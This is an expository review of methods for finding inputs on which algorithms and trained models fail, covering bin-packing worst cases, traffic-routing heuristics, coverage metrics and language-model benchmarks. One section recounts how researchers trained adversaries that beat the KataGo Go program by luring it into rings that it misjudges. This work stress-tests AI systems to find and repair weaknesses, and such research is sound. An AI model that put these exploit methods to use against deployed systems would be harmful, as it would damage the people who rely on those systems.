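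With ten items of size 1/10 and eleven of size 1/11, Best-Fit packs everything into two bins in only about one order in 29,000. The score approaches 1.5 as the numbers grow, which is how Nikoleit and colleagues raised the proven lower bound from 1.3 to 1.5. No instance that fits into two bins can score higher, because any two bins that Best-Fit uses together contain more than one bin's worth of items, so four bins would contain more than two bins' worth.

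FunSearch's untidy list already scored 1.498, and simplifying it by hand hardly changed the score. The simplification was useful because it let people see the pattern, extend it to any size and prove something about it.

### Why short programs find structured instances

Local search came close too. Its best list has 13 sizes, including 0.170, 0.202 and 0.219, that add up to 1.995, and Best-Fit needs a third bin for it in about 96 percent of orders. The items fit in two bins only if both are almost full, which leaves no room for mistakes. But the list doesn't show how to construct a longer one.

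If sizes have three decimal places, there are about 10^39 lists of 13 sizes, and very few of them consist of two repeated values. Local search changes every number independently, so it will almost never make seven of them equal, and if it did, the next random step would separate them. The one-line program contains only two numbers to choose. If each can be anything from 1 to 100, there are 10,000 possibilities, and changing a 6 to a 7 changes half the list at once while keeping the items equal.

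This method uses the counting argument about description length to the tester's advantage. Searching through short programs produces almost only instances with short descriptions, which a number-by-number search seldom finds. The method resembles sampling from the universal distribution, except that a language model chooses the programs and each one has to finish running.

A model that can write loops does not always write them. When Nikoleit and colleagues started FunSearch from a fixed list of numbers, it mostly replaced them with other numbers. It did better when the first program contained a loop, even though that program scored low. When it started from the best known construction, it scored high at first but improved little.

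The evolutionary part of the search may matter less than the form of the programs. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared an elaborate search system with two simple ways of sampling programs from a language model, on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each. One simple method equalled or beat the elaborate system on four of the problems, and the other did so on six. On one problem, allowing a larger class of functions improved the result more than any choice of search method did. None of the problems involved finding an algorithm's weak inputs, and Nikoleit and colleagues did not test simple sampling, so its value for that task is still unknown.

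### Using bad inputs to design better algorithms

Language models can also write the heuristics themselves. Systems such as FunSearch usually score each new heuristic on random inputs, so they may select one that does well on average but very badly in a small region. In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) started with demand pinning and used MetaOpt and XPlain to find inputs on which it did badly. They then used these inputs in place of the random ones. This change alone led FunSearch to better heuristics.

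The full system, Robusta, also develops a separate heuristic for each of five regions and uses a language model to turn the differences from the optimal routing into suggestions. On 1,500 bad inputs that the system had not used, Robusta's worst shortfall was 0.5 percent of the original heuristic's, compared with 14 percent for ordinary FunSearch, hence the reported 28-fold improvement. The average shortfall also fell, and the running time stayed about the same.

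MetaOpt and XPlain had found all of these test inputs for the original heuristic. MetaOpt needs a mathematical model of each algorithm it analyses, and the language models could not produce one for the heuristics they wrote. The new heuristics may therefore have weaknesses of their own that nobody searched for. The improvement was also much smaller when a heuristic developed on a small network was used on a larger one, where it reduced the worst shortfall from 46 to 27 percent.

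Two later systems keep searching for new bad inputs as the heuristics improve. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the search as a game between programs that solve instances and programs that generate them. Each new solver has to do well against a weighted mixture of all the generators so far, so fixing one weakness is less likely to bring back an old one. The resulting heuristics did better on unfamiliar instances than those from the same search with a fixed generator.

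*MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) divides the possible instances into a grid by features such as the typical distance between points, and keeps a specialist heuristic for each cell. To find useful instances, it takes two heuristics and searches for inputs on which one does much worse than the other. A decision tree then describes where each one does better.

### What the searches need and what they miss

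Calculating R requires the optimal value, which is often as hard to find as a bad instance. This limits most searches to small instances. When Ke and colleagues cannot establish the optimal value for a packing problem, they use a lower bound on it, but a generator may then find instances where the bound is too low rather than instances where the solver does badly. For example, three items of size 0.6 have a total volume of 1.8, which gives a lower bound of two bins of size 1. No two of the items fit together, so a heuristic that uses three bins is optimal. The bound that Ke and colleagues use is better than total volume, but it can also be too low. Comparing two heuristics, as Gungordu and colleagues do, avoids the need for an optimal value but misses inputs on which both do equally badly.

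When answers are either right or wrong, the search needs a reliable checker. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes a system that looks for inputs on which programs submitted to coding contests fail. If its language model identifies a possible bug in how a program handles disconnected networks, the system tests the program on two unconnected points. Before the search begins, the system calibrates one tool that rejects inputs the contest would not allow and another that judges the outputs. Scoring errors are a practical risk. A bug in Nikoleit and colleagues' code caused it to underestimate the length of some knapsack lists, though their later proof does not depend on that code.

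The searches can also take a lot of computation. For bin packing, FunSearch made ten runs of 2,400 programs each, and scoring each working program took 10,000 runs of Best-Fit. MetaOpt had to split large networks into parts and restrict demands to a few values, such as zero, the threshold and the maximum. On a 12-node network, restricting the demands reduced the gap it found for demand pinning by about 4 percent.

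Every search also favours the instances that its generator can easily express. MetaOpt handles only algorithms that people can write as certain kinds of optimisation or constraint problem, and program search favours instances built from repetition and simple formulas. If a heuristic fails mainly on irregular instances, local search may do better. On one of the clustering problems where Nikoleit and colleagues had little success, local search improved on the best known instance slightly more than FunSearch did.

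A search that finds no bad inputs is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm is safe. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) makes the same distinction about Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which can find constructions but does not prove bounds that hold for every possible construction. MetaOpt can sometimes both find bad inputs and prove a limit on how badly an algorithm can do. It proved that one packing heuristic never uses more than eight bins for inputs that fit into six. On large networks, however, the gap it reports is only a lower limit on the worst case.

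A successful search does not show that anyone will meet the instance in practice. The bin-packing example does not depend on exact fractions. If the sizes are 0.16 and 0.14 instead of 1/6 and 1/7, Best-Fit still needs a third bin in about 90 percent of orders. But the items must come in two sizes and almost fill two bins. The loss is also only one bin, which would hardly matter to a company filling thousands. For large packings, FunSearch found no interpretable instances that improved on the known results.

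None of these searches estimates Q(F), the share of real use that falls in the failure region. A single list of traffic demands may never recur, so its frequency is of little use. A description of a region is more helpful because an operator can count how often past traffic matched it. According to Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, Microsoft chose demand pinning because the demands it handles badly are less common. An operator who can recognise those demands can use a specialised heuristic for them and keep the fast one for ordinary traffic.

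## Searching for failure regions in trained models

MetaOpt can search for inputs that make demand pinning perform badly because people can write the routing rule as equations. Nobody can do this for a trained model, whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. The tester has to run the model and examine its outputs.

It can also be harder to tell whether an output is wrong. A packing heuristic clearly does badly if it fills three bins when two would do, but readers may disagree about whether a summary leaves out something important. One way to avoid this problem is to look for failures that a program can check. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes searches for chess games in which a model trained on move sequences plays an illegal move. In one version, the opponent always plays the legal move that makes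 some illegal reply most probable. A program can check each failure against the rules of chess, and an opponent that plays random legal moves provides a baseline for the search.

A real failure on one input may be an isolated error or part of a failure region, and finding out which takes further tests.

### From one failure to a region

Suppose a travel company's language model gives the wrong journey time in reply to a long email about a night train. The tester first shortens the email, removing details for as long as the failure persists. The model still fails without the customer's name, the ticket price and the hotel, when the input is only "A train leaves at 23:40 and arrives at 01:15. How long is the journey?" A shortened input can fail for a different reason from the original, so the tester should check that the model is still making the same kind of error.

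Next, the tester changes one property at a time. The model still fails if the train becomes a film or if 23:40 becomes 11:40 pm, but it succeeds if the journey ends before midnight. This suggests that the failure region consists of durations that cross midnight. If the model's output is partly random, the tester needs to try each version several times.

The tester guessed this description from a handful of inputs and needs to test it on new ones. Suppose the model fails on 41 of 50 new questions about durations that cross midnight, and on 1 of 50 similar questions about durations that don't. The failure rate in the region is then about 82 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 69 to 90 percent. If the model had instead answered all 50 midnight questions correctly, the rule of three would have given a 95 percent upper confidence bound of 6 percent on its failure rate for such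 questions. The original failure would then be either isolated or caused by some property that the tester had not varied.

The last step is to estimate how often such inputs occur in use. If 30 of 10,000 recent emails ask about a duration that crosses midnight, the model probably gets about 0.25 percent of all emails wrong for this reason. Checking its answers to those 30 emails would show whether the test questions resemble real ones.

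### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

Researchers have studied one failure region especially closely, in programs that play the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and touching stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

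KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead from the most promising moves. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. With 4,096 visits, the 2022 version was much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary started with a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own side of the games. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required running the network on any position but not seeing its weights. Because a random player never beats a strong one, the adversary first faced early versions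 of KataGo, then later ones, and finally versions that used increasing amounts of search.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing early, which ended the game while the computer scoring rules gave the adversary more points. This worked in 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, and training the adversary took 0.13 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games that followed.

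They repeated the training against this protected version, and the new adversary found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, and often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. The attack also works on KataGo without the protection:

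| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes positions in which KataGo missed the correct move even after a billion visits. The adversary nevertheless loses to amateurs.

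Several findings show that this failure is a region and not a memorised sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a professional beat virtually anyone. Other people used the strategy against several other leading programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs.

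The researchers also compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. KataGo's internal activity was similar for both up to the network's 25th layer, but in the 26th it differed strongly in a few places.

### Why ordinary opponents had not exposed it

People had played against KataGo and studied its games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. In self-play, both sides wrongly consider the ring safe and have no reason to attack it, so the training games contain few examples in which such a ring dies. Skilled human opponents would not have found the weakness easily either, because the adversary's moves are bad against anyone who judges the ring correctly. The failure mass was close to zero in ordinary games but close to one against an opponent trained to reach the region.

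Self-play can leave errors even in games simple enough to solve completely. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu trained programs on Connect Four and on Chomp, a game of taking bites from a grid. The programs played strongly but not perfectly. Adding the known best moves to the training data helped a great deal, producing perfect games on a 10-by-11 Chomp board but not on a 9-by-10 board or in Connect Four.

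### How later defences fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

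In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against later KataGo networks and against two other defences. One defence alternated between attack and repair for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly.

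| Program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to recapture, but a rule against repeating positions forbids this. The attack becomes less effective as KataGo searches more.

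Each attacker had a different amount of training, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, puts the December 2023 network's ring losses at only 27 percent at 65,536 visits. The higher figure for May 2024 came from a different adversary, so it doesn't show that the network had become worse.

The transformer result is evidence against the theory that convolutional networks cause the weakness by judging groups too locally. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a more likely cause, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. Combining convolutional and transformer designs seems to help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a mixed network judged rings more accurately in tests covering 720 games. In an earlier version of that work, *ResTNet*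 (2024), the attack succeeded 70.44 percent of the time on average against the original network and significantly less often against the mixed one, though Tseng and colleagues note that the mixed network remained vulnerable.

KataGo's main training run began switching to transformers in August 2026, according to its training website. The site calculates the new networks' ratings from games against other KataGo networks, and such games did not expose the ring weakness before. The vision transformer's losses are a reason to test the new networks with a fresh adversary, although the new networks may do better because they are stronger.

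Another recent result shows how unusual the ring strategy is. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). The deciding game was a quiet contest over territory. Shin needed extra stones to win by playing well, but Pelrine could win with the ring even after giving stones to KataGo.

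### Learning from weaker versions

Training the ring adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. Some methods don't train an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which searches directly for a varied set of situations in which a given program does badly.

An older idea is to learn from failures during the system's training. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested programs that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid upright. They wanted to predict the probability of failure from a given starting condition, such as the shape of the track. But a typical fully trained humanoid fell only once in 110,000 attempts, so collecting enough falls to learn from would have taken longer than training it.

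Earlier versions of the humanoid fell much more often than the final one. Uesato and colleagues used those falls to train a network to predict the risk of a fall from the starting condition and the stage of training. To test the final version, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. The table shows the median number of attempts this took.

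| Task | Random testing | Guided by the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The predictor can also help to estimate the overall failure rate by importance sampling. If P′ is the distribution that favours risky inputs, the estimate varies least when P′ minimises

the sum of P(x)² × f(x) / P′(x) over all x

The minimum occurs when P′(x) is proportional to P(x) × √f(x). For example, if two starting conditions are equally common in P, and one always leads to failure while the other does so once in 100 attempts, the first should get ten times as many tests. On the humanoid, estimating the failure rate within a factor of three with 95 percent confidence took 15,000 attempts with this method and 510,000 with random testing.

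An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as every start that can fail has a predicted risk above zero. It is a more serious problem if the final version fails in ways that earlier versions did not. In Go, an attack on KataGo's latest 2022 network also worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a still earlier one. An attack on the earliest of these three versions did not transfer to the later networks. So old failures are a good guide only if they come from versions similar enough to the final one.

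### Grouping questions by which models fail

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) compares different language models instead of successive versions of one. It searches existing benchmarks for questions that the same models get wrong, even if the questions come from different subjects. It doesn't generate new inputs at this stage.

Saban collected 2,664 tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. He kept the 1,253 that at least one of four leading models failed, and recorded which of 18 models passed each one. The 18 included GPT-5.4, recent Claude models and twelve older open models. He then grouped tasks with similar pass records, giving a small weight to the meaning of each task's text. GPT-5.4 wrote a label for each group based on five examples.

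This produced 25 groups, and about 87 percent of them contained tasks from more than one benchmark. For instance, some general-knowledge questions were in the same group as programming tasks.

To check whether the groups arose by chance, Saban shuffled each model's results across the tasks, which keeps its pass rate but removes any link with other models' failures. In 1,000 shuffles, the groups never fitted the shuffled results as well as the real ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method formed the groups to fit the real results and did not form new ones for each shuffle. More than half of the results were also missing, mostly because the older models had not been tested on three benchmarks. The method filled these gaps with each model's average, which may itself make tasks from those benchmarks look alike.

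A better check leaves out one model, forms the groups from the other 17, and tests whether those groups help to diagnose the missing model. With 50 tasks spread across the groups, Saban could rank the model's weaknesses with a *Kendall's tau* of 0.81, which means that about 90 percent of pairs of groups were in the right order, ignoring ties. Fifty random tasks scored 0.34, or about 67 percent of pairs, and 50 tasks spread evenly over the benchmarks scored 0.64. With 100 tasks, spreading them over the benchmarks worked about as well as spreading them across the groups.

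The groups are only candidate failure regions. A list of which models failed doesn't describe the tasks in a way that anyone can check before running the models, and a label based on five examples may not fit the rest of the group. GPT-5.4 also wrote 1,203 new tasks aimed at the groups, and comparing failure rates on these would directly test the labels.

Some of the failures may not be real. All four leading models failed the same 836 of the 2,664 tasks, or 31 percent, which is surprisingly high for a collection that includes GSM8K, on which the median model in Faghih and colleagues' study scored 94 percent. Most of the scoring used automatic checks, such as running the code a model wrote, but errors in answer keys or scoring programs would also make many models fail together. Someone should read a sample of these tasks before treating them as a shared weakness.

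Saban also applied the method to 363 conversation tasks and five models. In the largest group, all five models failed all 162 tasks, most of which came deep into a conversation. A tester can check depth in advance and vary it without changing anything else, so this group would be a good place to start.

### Looking for questions a model passes half the time

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposes *Dynamic Boundary Evaluation*, which looks for questions that a model answers correctly about half the time. Questions that it always passes or always fails give little information about exactly how capable it is. For example, two leading models scored 91.3 and 90.4 percent on one science benchmark but were more than 20 points apart on a harder one.

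The method builds each question from a simple request and a few additions that make it harder. For example, it might add a word limit and a ban on commas to a request to describe a city. With 823 writing requests and 83 possible constraints, one request and three constraints can be combined in about 76 million ways, before excluding constraints that conflict. Another category starts with factual questions and adds pressure on the model to change its answer.

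The search scores each question by

1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is the share of tries that the model passes. The score is 1 if the model passes half the time and 0 if it always passes or always fails. The search then favours the requests and constraints that have scored well. If the questions turn out to be too easy it adds more constraints, and if they are too hard it uses fewer.

To compare models, Wang, Yu and Zhang place questions and models on one scale, using the formula

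probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model passes a question half the time when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and 95 percent of the time when its ability is 3 units higher. Nine reference models answered each question 40 times to establish its difficulty. A new model first answers these questions, and the search creates more only if the model's ability lies outside the range they cover. Wang, Yu and Zhang report that the resulting tests cover a wider range of models without scores bunching at the top or bottom.

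Even with 40 tries per question, a measured pass rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 15 points, so some questions will score near 50 percent by chance and need to be retested. For the writing tasks, a program can check whether the model obeyed the constraints. Because the method selects questions by how models perform on them, the pass rates do not estimate reliability in everyday use.

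The method is also poorly suited to finding failure regions specific to one model. Before fixing the scale, it discards any question for which none of the nine models has a pass rate between 20 and 80 percent. It therefore removes a question that eight models always pass and one always fails. This makes sense for measuring general ability, since such a question does not fit a single scale from easy to hard, but a tester looking for structured failures would want to keep it.

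### Whether the inputs are natural

A search may find inputs that nobody would ever submit, and fixing those could waste effort. Wang and colleagues make a similar criticism of another study from the same year, in which researchers made KataGo play badly by adding two stones to the board. In the resulting game record, KataGo had just played a poor move that it might never have chosen. An opponent who could choose KataGo's moves would also have easier ways to win.

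The ring adversary is less open to this criticism because it makes only legal moves and KataGo chooses all its own replies. Even so, its positions almost never arose between ordinary players, so the weakness hardly mattered to people who used KataGo only to analyse normal games. It began to matter to anyone using KataGo to play against opponents who had read about the strategy.

One way to keep a search realistic is to draw all its candidates from the expected distribution of inputs, as Uesato and colleagues did, but the search will then miss failures that only a deliberate opponent would cause. Another is to search freely, then use shrinking and variation to check whether a strange input has a natural counterpart. A bizarre email about a night train would be worth investigating if it led to the midnight error, but not if the model failed only on its exact wording.

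### Repairing examples without repairing the region

Once a search has found failures, developers can add them to the training data, which worked well against known attacks in Go. In the nine-round experiment, each repaired version quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. But each new adversary found another way to use a ring, varying its size, location or the arrangement of stones inside. People barely notice these differences and can defend against all these attacks in much the same way.

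The same thing can happen outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a network that identifies errors in a quantum computer from its measurements. An attacking program learned which measurements to alter and succeeded 91.2 percent of the time. Retraining the network reduced this to 16.2 percent but also lowered its normal accuracy from about 96 to 94.5 percent. Successful attacks at the original weak spot fell by 96 percent, but a newly trained attacker found another that the first had not used.

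Testing only on old failures can give false reassurance. Uesato and colleagues replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This was often much faster than random testing, but one humanoid passed all of these tests and still failed from other starting conditions. A better way to test a repair is to use variants of the old failures that the developers kept out of the training data, then search the repaired model for new failures.

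A comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* distinguishes two possible explanations for KataGo's failures. KataGo may have nearly the right concept with a few bugs that more training could remove, or there may be "a huge field of miscalibrations" that new adversaries can keep exploiting. Later results don't fully settle which is correct. Most of the effective attacks still use rings, which suggests one broad failure region that training has only partly covered, but the gift attack shows other weaknesses too.

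Partial repairs make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81 percent of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness. The main obstacle is the computation needed to find the attacks, which in their nine rounds was 18 times as much as the repairs required. They suggest developing attack methods that need less computation, or training against a varied population of opponents to expose the program to such strategies before anyone uses them against it.

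## What coverage metrics measure and what they miss

When a search stops finding failures, or the money for testing runs out, someone has to judge whether the tests were broad enough. A *coverage metric* gives them a number to go by:

coverage = items on a list that the tests exercised / all items on the list

A coverage metric measures the share of items on a list that a set of tests has reached. The list might contain the lines of a program, pairs of settings, the neurons of a network or the subjects of an exam. Testers can usually calculate coverage without knowing the correct answers, so measuring it takes little effort. But the result depends on which items the list includes.

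The travel company's model miscalculates journeys that cross midnight. Suppose the company lists four properties of a customer's question: the means of transport, the clock format, the language and the length. It could test every combination, reach 100 percent coverage, and never ask about a journey that crosses midnight. Adding that property to the list would expose the error within a few tests, but someone would first have to suspect that it mattered.

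### Combinations of settings

To measure *combinatorial coverage*, testers describe each test by a set of *factors*, each with one of several possible values. A set of tests has *t-way* coverage when it includes every combination of values for every group of t factors.

Ten factors that can each be on or off form 45 pairs with four combinations each, so the two-way list has 180 items. Testing all 1,024 settings would cover the list, but six tests are enough. In one test, every factor is off, which covers the both-off combination for every pair. Each factor is on in three of the other five tests, and because there are exactly ten ways to choose three tests from five, each factor can have a different set. Any two of these sets share at least one test, so both factors are on together at least once. Each set also contains a test that the other lacks, which covers the two mixed combinations.

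The three-way list has 120 × 8 = 960 triples of values. Each test exercises 120 of them, so six tests can exercise at most 720, leaving at least 240 untested. The design above repeats some triples and leaves 300 untested. If a failure requires one particular triple, and every triple is equally likely to be the one, this design has a 31 percent chance of missing it, compared with 45 percent for six random tests.

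With so few values, random testing soon does almost as well as a careful design, since 35 random tests miss a given triple less than 1 percent of the time. Careful designs help more when tests are expensive or factors have many values. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) describes a system with three options each for its payment server, web server, browser and database. Ten tests cover every pair of options, while testing every full combination takes 81.

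How much combinatorial coverage guarantees depends on how many factors real faults involve. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) cites research on real software systems in which testing all pairs of factor values would find 70 percent of the faults, all triples 90 percent, and all six-way combinations 100 percent. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) gives lower figures, about half for pairs and over 99 percent for six-way combinations. Both sets of figures support the view that most software faults involve few factors.

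In *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020), researchers planted faults in train-control programs. Two-way tests caught 52 percent of them on average, three-way tests 57 percent and four-way tests 60 percent. Planted faults may differ from real ones. The study also suggests that tests would do better if they accounted for timing and the system's current state. If the tests vary neither, adding more combinations of input values may not help much.

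The Pentium flaw also depended on many factors at once. If each bit of the divisor is a factor, each of the five opening bit patterns that can trigger the error fixes ten factors, four bits followed by six ones. Six-way coverage would guarantee a test with the six ones, but not one that also has the right four bits before them and a dividend that triggers the error. Raising t soon becomes impractical, because fifty on/off factors have 4,900 two-way combinations and about a billion six-way ones.

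For trained models, the factors can be input features and the correct answer, as in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022). Testers have to divide continuous quantities such as brightness into ranges, and they can miss a failure confined to a small part of one range. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) mentions newer measures based on the difference between two sets. Such a measure could compare recent real inputs with a test set and give the share of combinations that users produce but the tests lack. This would be more useful than coverage of an abstract list, because it would partly show where use differs from testing.

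### Neurons

Coverage can also be measured over a neural network's *neurons*, the units that each compute a number, or activation, on the way from input to output. In 2017 Pei and colleagues introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test, with a testing tool called DeepXplore. Like a line of code that has never run, a neuron that has never been active might be involved in behaviour nobody has tested.

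Neuron coverage can easily reach 100 percent. A single test that activated every neuron would do it, even though ten neurons alone have 1,024 combinations of active and inactive. Later researchers therefore proposed more detailed metrics. One divides the range of values that each neuron took during training into sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. *Boundary coverage* counts how often neurons go above or below that range. Other researchers, mostly working on image recognition, questioned whether such metrics had much to do with a model's quality.

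*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these metrics on language models ranging from BERT to Llama 2. On BERT, 5,000 ordinary texts activated every neuron at the lowest threshold, so coverage could not rise further.

The main experiment started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 slightly altered texts that the model got wrong or 5,000 similarly altered texts that it still got right. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" in a question left the model's answer unchanged, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made the answer wrong. If coverage were a good sign of failures, it should have risen much more with the texts that caused errors. The table gives the rise in percentage points for models of the GPT-2 and Llama type.

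| Metric | Altered texts, still right | Altered texts, now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, highest threshold | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Sections of each neuron's range (100 sections) | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |

Across all metrics and models, the difference averaged about 0.3 points. Many of the individual differences were statistically significant, so errors have some effect, but nearly all the rise occurred because the texts were new.

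The metrics were better at detecting repetitive test sets. Ren and colleagues compared a set of 5,000 different texts with sets made by altering a small sample of them many times. Coverage ranked the sets correctly by variety in 44 of 56 cases. It also usually rose when a set contained two categories of text instead of one. A coverage metric might therefore reveal that a benchmark's 1,000 questions come from only 50 templates. One newer metric, based on how neurons vary together, sometimes fell when the researchers added tests, because it measures how spread out the activations are rather than what share of a list the tests cover.

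### Concepts

Learning that neuron 4,017 was never active doesn't help anyone write a better test, because nobody knows what sort of question would activate it. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer et al., 2026) uses features with readable labels instead. The features come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to reconstruct a language model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Many of these features respond to one recognisable subject, such as English football. A language model labels each feature based on texts that strongly activate it. Bohacek and colleagues call the features *concepts*, and the dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B has about 65,000 of them.

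For each question i and concept c, they calculate s(c, i), the average activation of c over the question's tokens. A concept's coverage in a benchmark is

the sum of s(c, i) over all questions / the average of that sum over all concepts

A value of 1 means the concept is as prominent as the average concept. A concept counts as missing if its average value over several benchmarks is almost zero.

A similar formula gives the model's performance on a concept:

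the sum of m(i) × s(c, i) / the sum of s(c, i)

where m(i) is the model's score on question i, from 0 to 1. Suppose a concept has activations of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on three questions, and the model gets only the first one wrong. Its accuracy is 67 percent, but its score for the concept is 20 percent.

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to five open models with up to about 8 billion parameters. The main set of ten benchmarks covered mathematics, reasoning, factual knowledge and social bias. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 1 percent of the concepts (314) were missing from all ten benchmarks, and every benchmark but one lacked at least 30 percent of the concepts. Gaps in a single benchmark are often reasonable, since a mathematics test does not need questions about football. The researchers therefore had another language model pick out missing concepts that seemed relevant to a benchmark's purpose.

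Many of the missing or rare concepts concerned the assistant's own behaviour, such as explaining why it needs more information. This may be partly because the method, in its standard form, reads only the benchmark's questions, while an assistant's explanations would mostly appear in its answers.

Other gaps are easier to confirm. Compilers and computer security were among the rarest subjects in SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, and none of the 12 software projects it draws on is a compiler or a security tool. In MMLU, the concepts for Cuba and military conflict hardly ever occurred together, and Bohacek and colleagues report that a keyword search and manual review found no question on the Cuban Missile Crisis. A list of single concepts would not reveal this gap in two-way coverage.

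Llama's lowest-scoring concepts included politely refusing requests, formatting historical dates, and cooking times in recipes. A low score can also mean that a concept tends to appear in hard questions, and the method does not correct for this.

Some of the researchers' checks are more convincing than others. Scores changed little when the researchers repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the questions, so the results do not depend on a few examples. Using the dictionary of a different model, Gemma 2, produced similar themes but not the same concepts. The typical score fell when they removed the questions most closely linked to the best-scoring concepts, but this is weak support because removing questions that a model mostly gets right should lower its scores anyway.

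Qwen3-4B had a low score on a concept labelled "Foreign languages, names", and one experiment tested this weakness directly. The model solved a logic problem about two unnamed people in eight of ten tries, but in only three of ten when the people were called Omar and Mahmoud. With so few tries, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time if the names made no difference. The experiment also didn't test English names, so the cause could be names in general. A stronger test would use many problems and several kinds of names.

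A more basic limitation is that the list comes from the model itself. If a model does not distinguish journeys that cross midnight from other journeys, its dictionary will contain no concept for them. EvalTree, an earlier method, avoids this problem by grouping a benchmark's own questions by the skills they need and flagging groups with low accuracy. However, it cannot find a subject that the benchmark leaves out.

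### Maps of instances

A list can also consist of regions on a map. Smith-Miles and Muñoz (2022), in *Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*, describe how to draw one:

1. Collect instances from many sources and run several algorithms on them.
2. Measure features of each instance, and keep those that are related to the algorithms' performance.
3. Combine these features into two coordinates, chosen so that features and performance change as steadily as possible across the map.
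4. Use the limits of the features to draw a boundary beyond which no instance can lie.
5. Mark each algorithm's *footprint*, the area where it does well.

Coverage is the share of the bounded area that the test instances occupy. For SAT formulas, the features could include structural measures such as modularity.

One example compares two leading algorithms for university timetabling on 8,199 instances, mapped using seven features selected from 32. One algorithm did better on 26 percent of the instances, the other did better on 29 percent, and they tied on the rest. These overall results are close, but the map shows that the better choice depends on the number of spare seats. The algorithm based on simulated annealing did best when rooms had over 400 more seats than the courses needed, and its rival did best when there were 200 to 400 spare seats.

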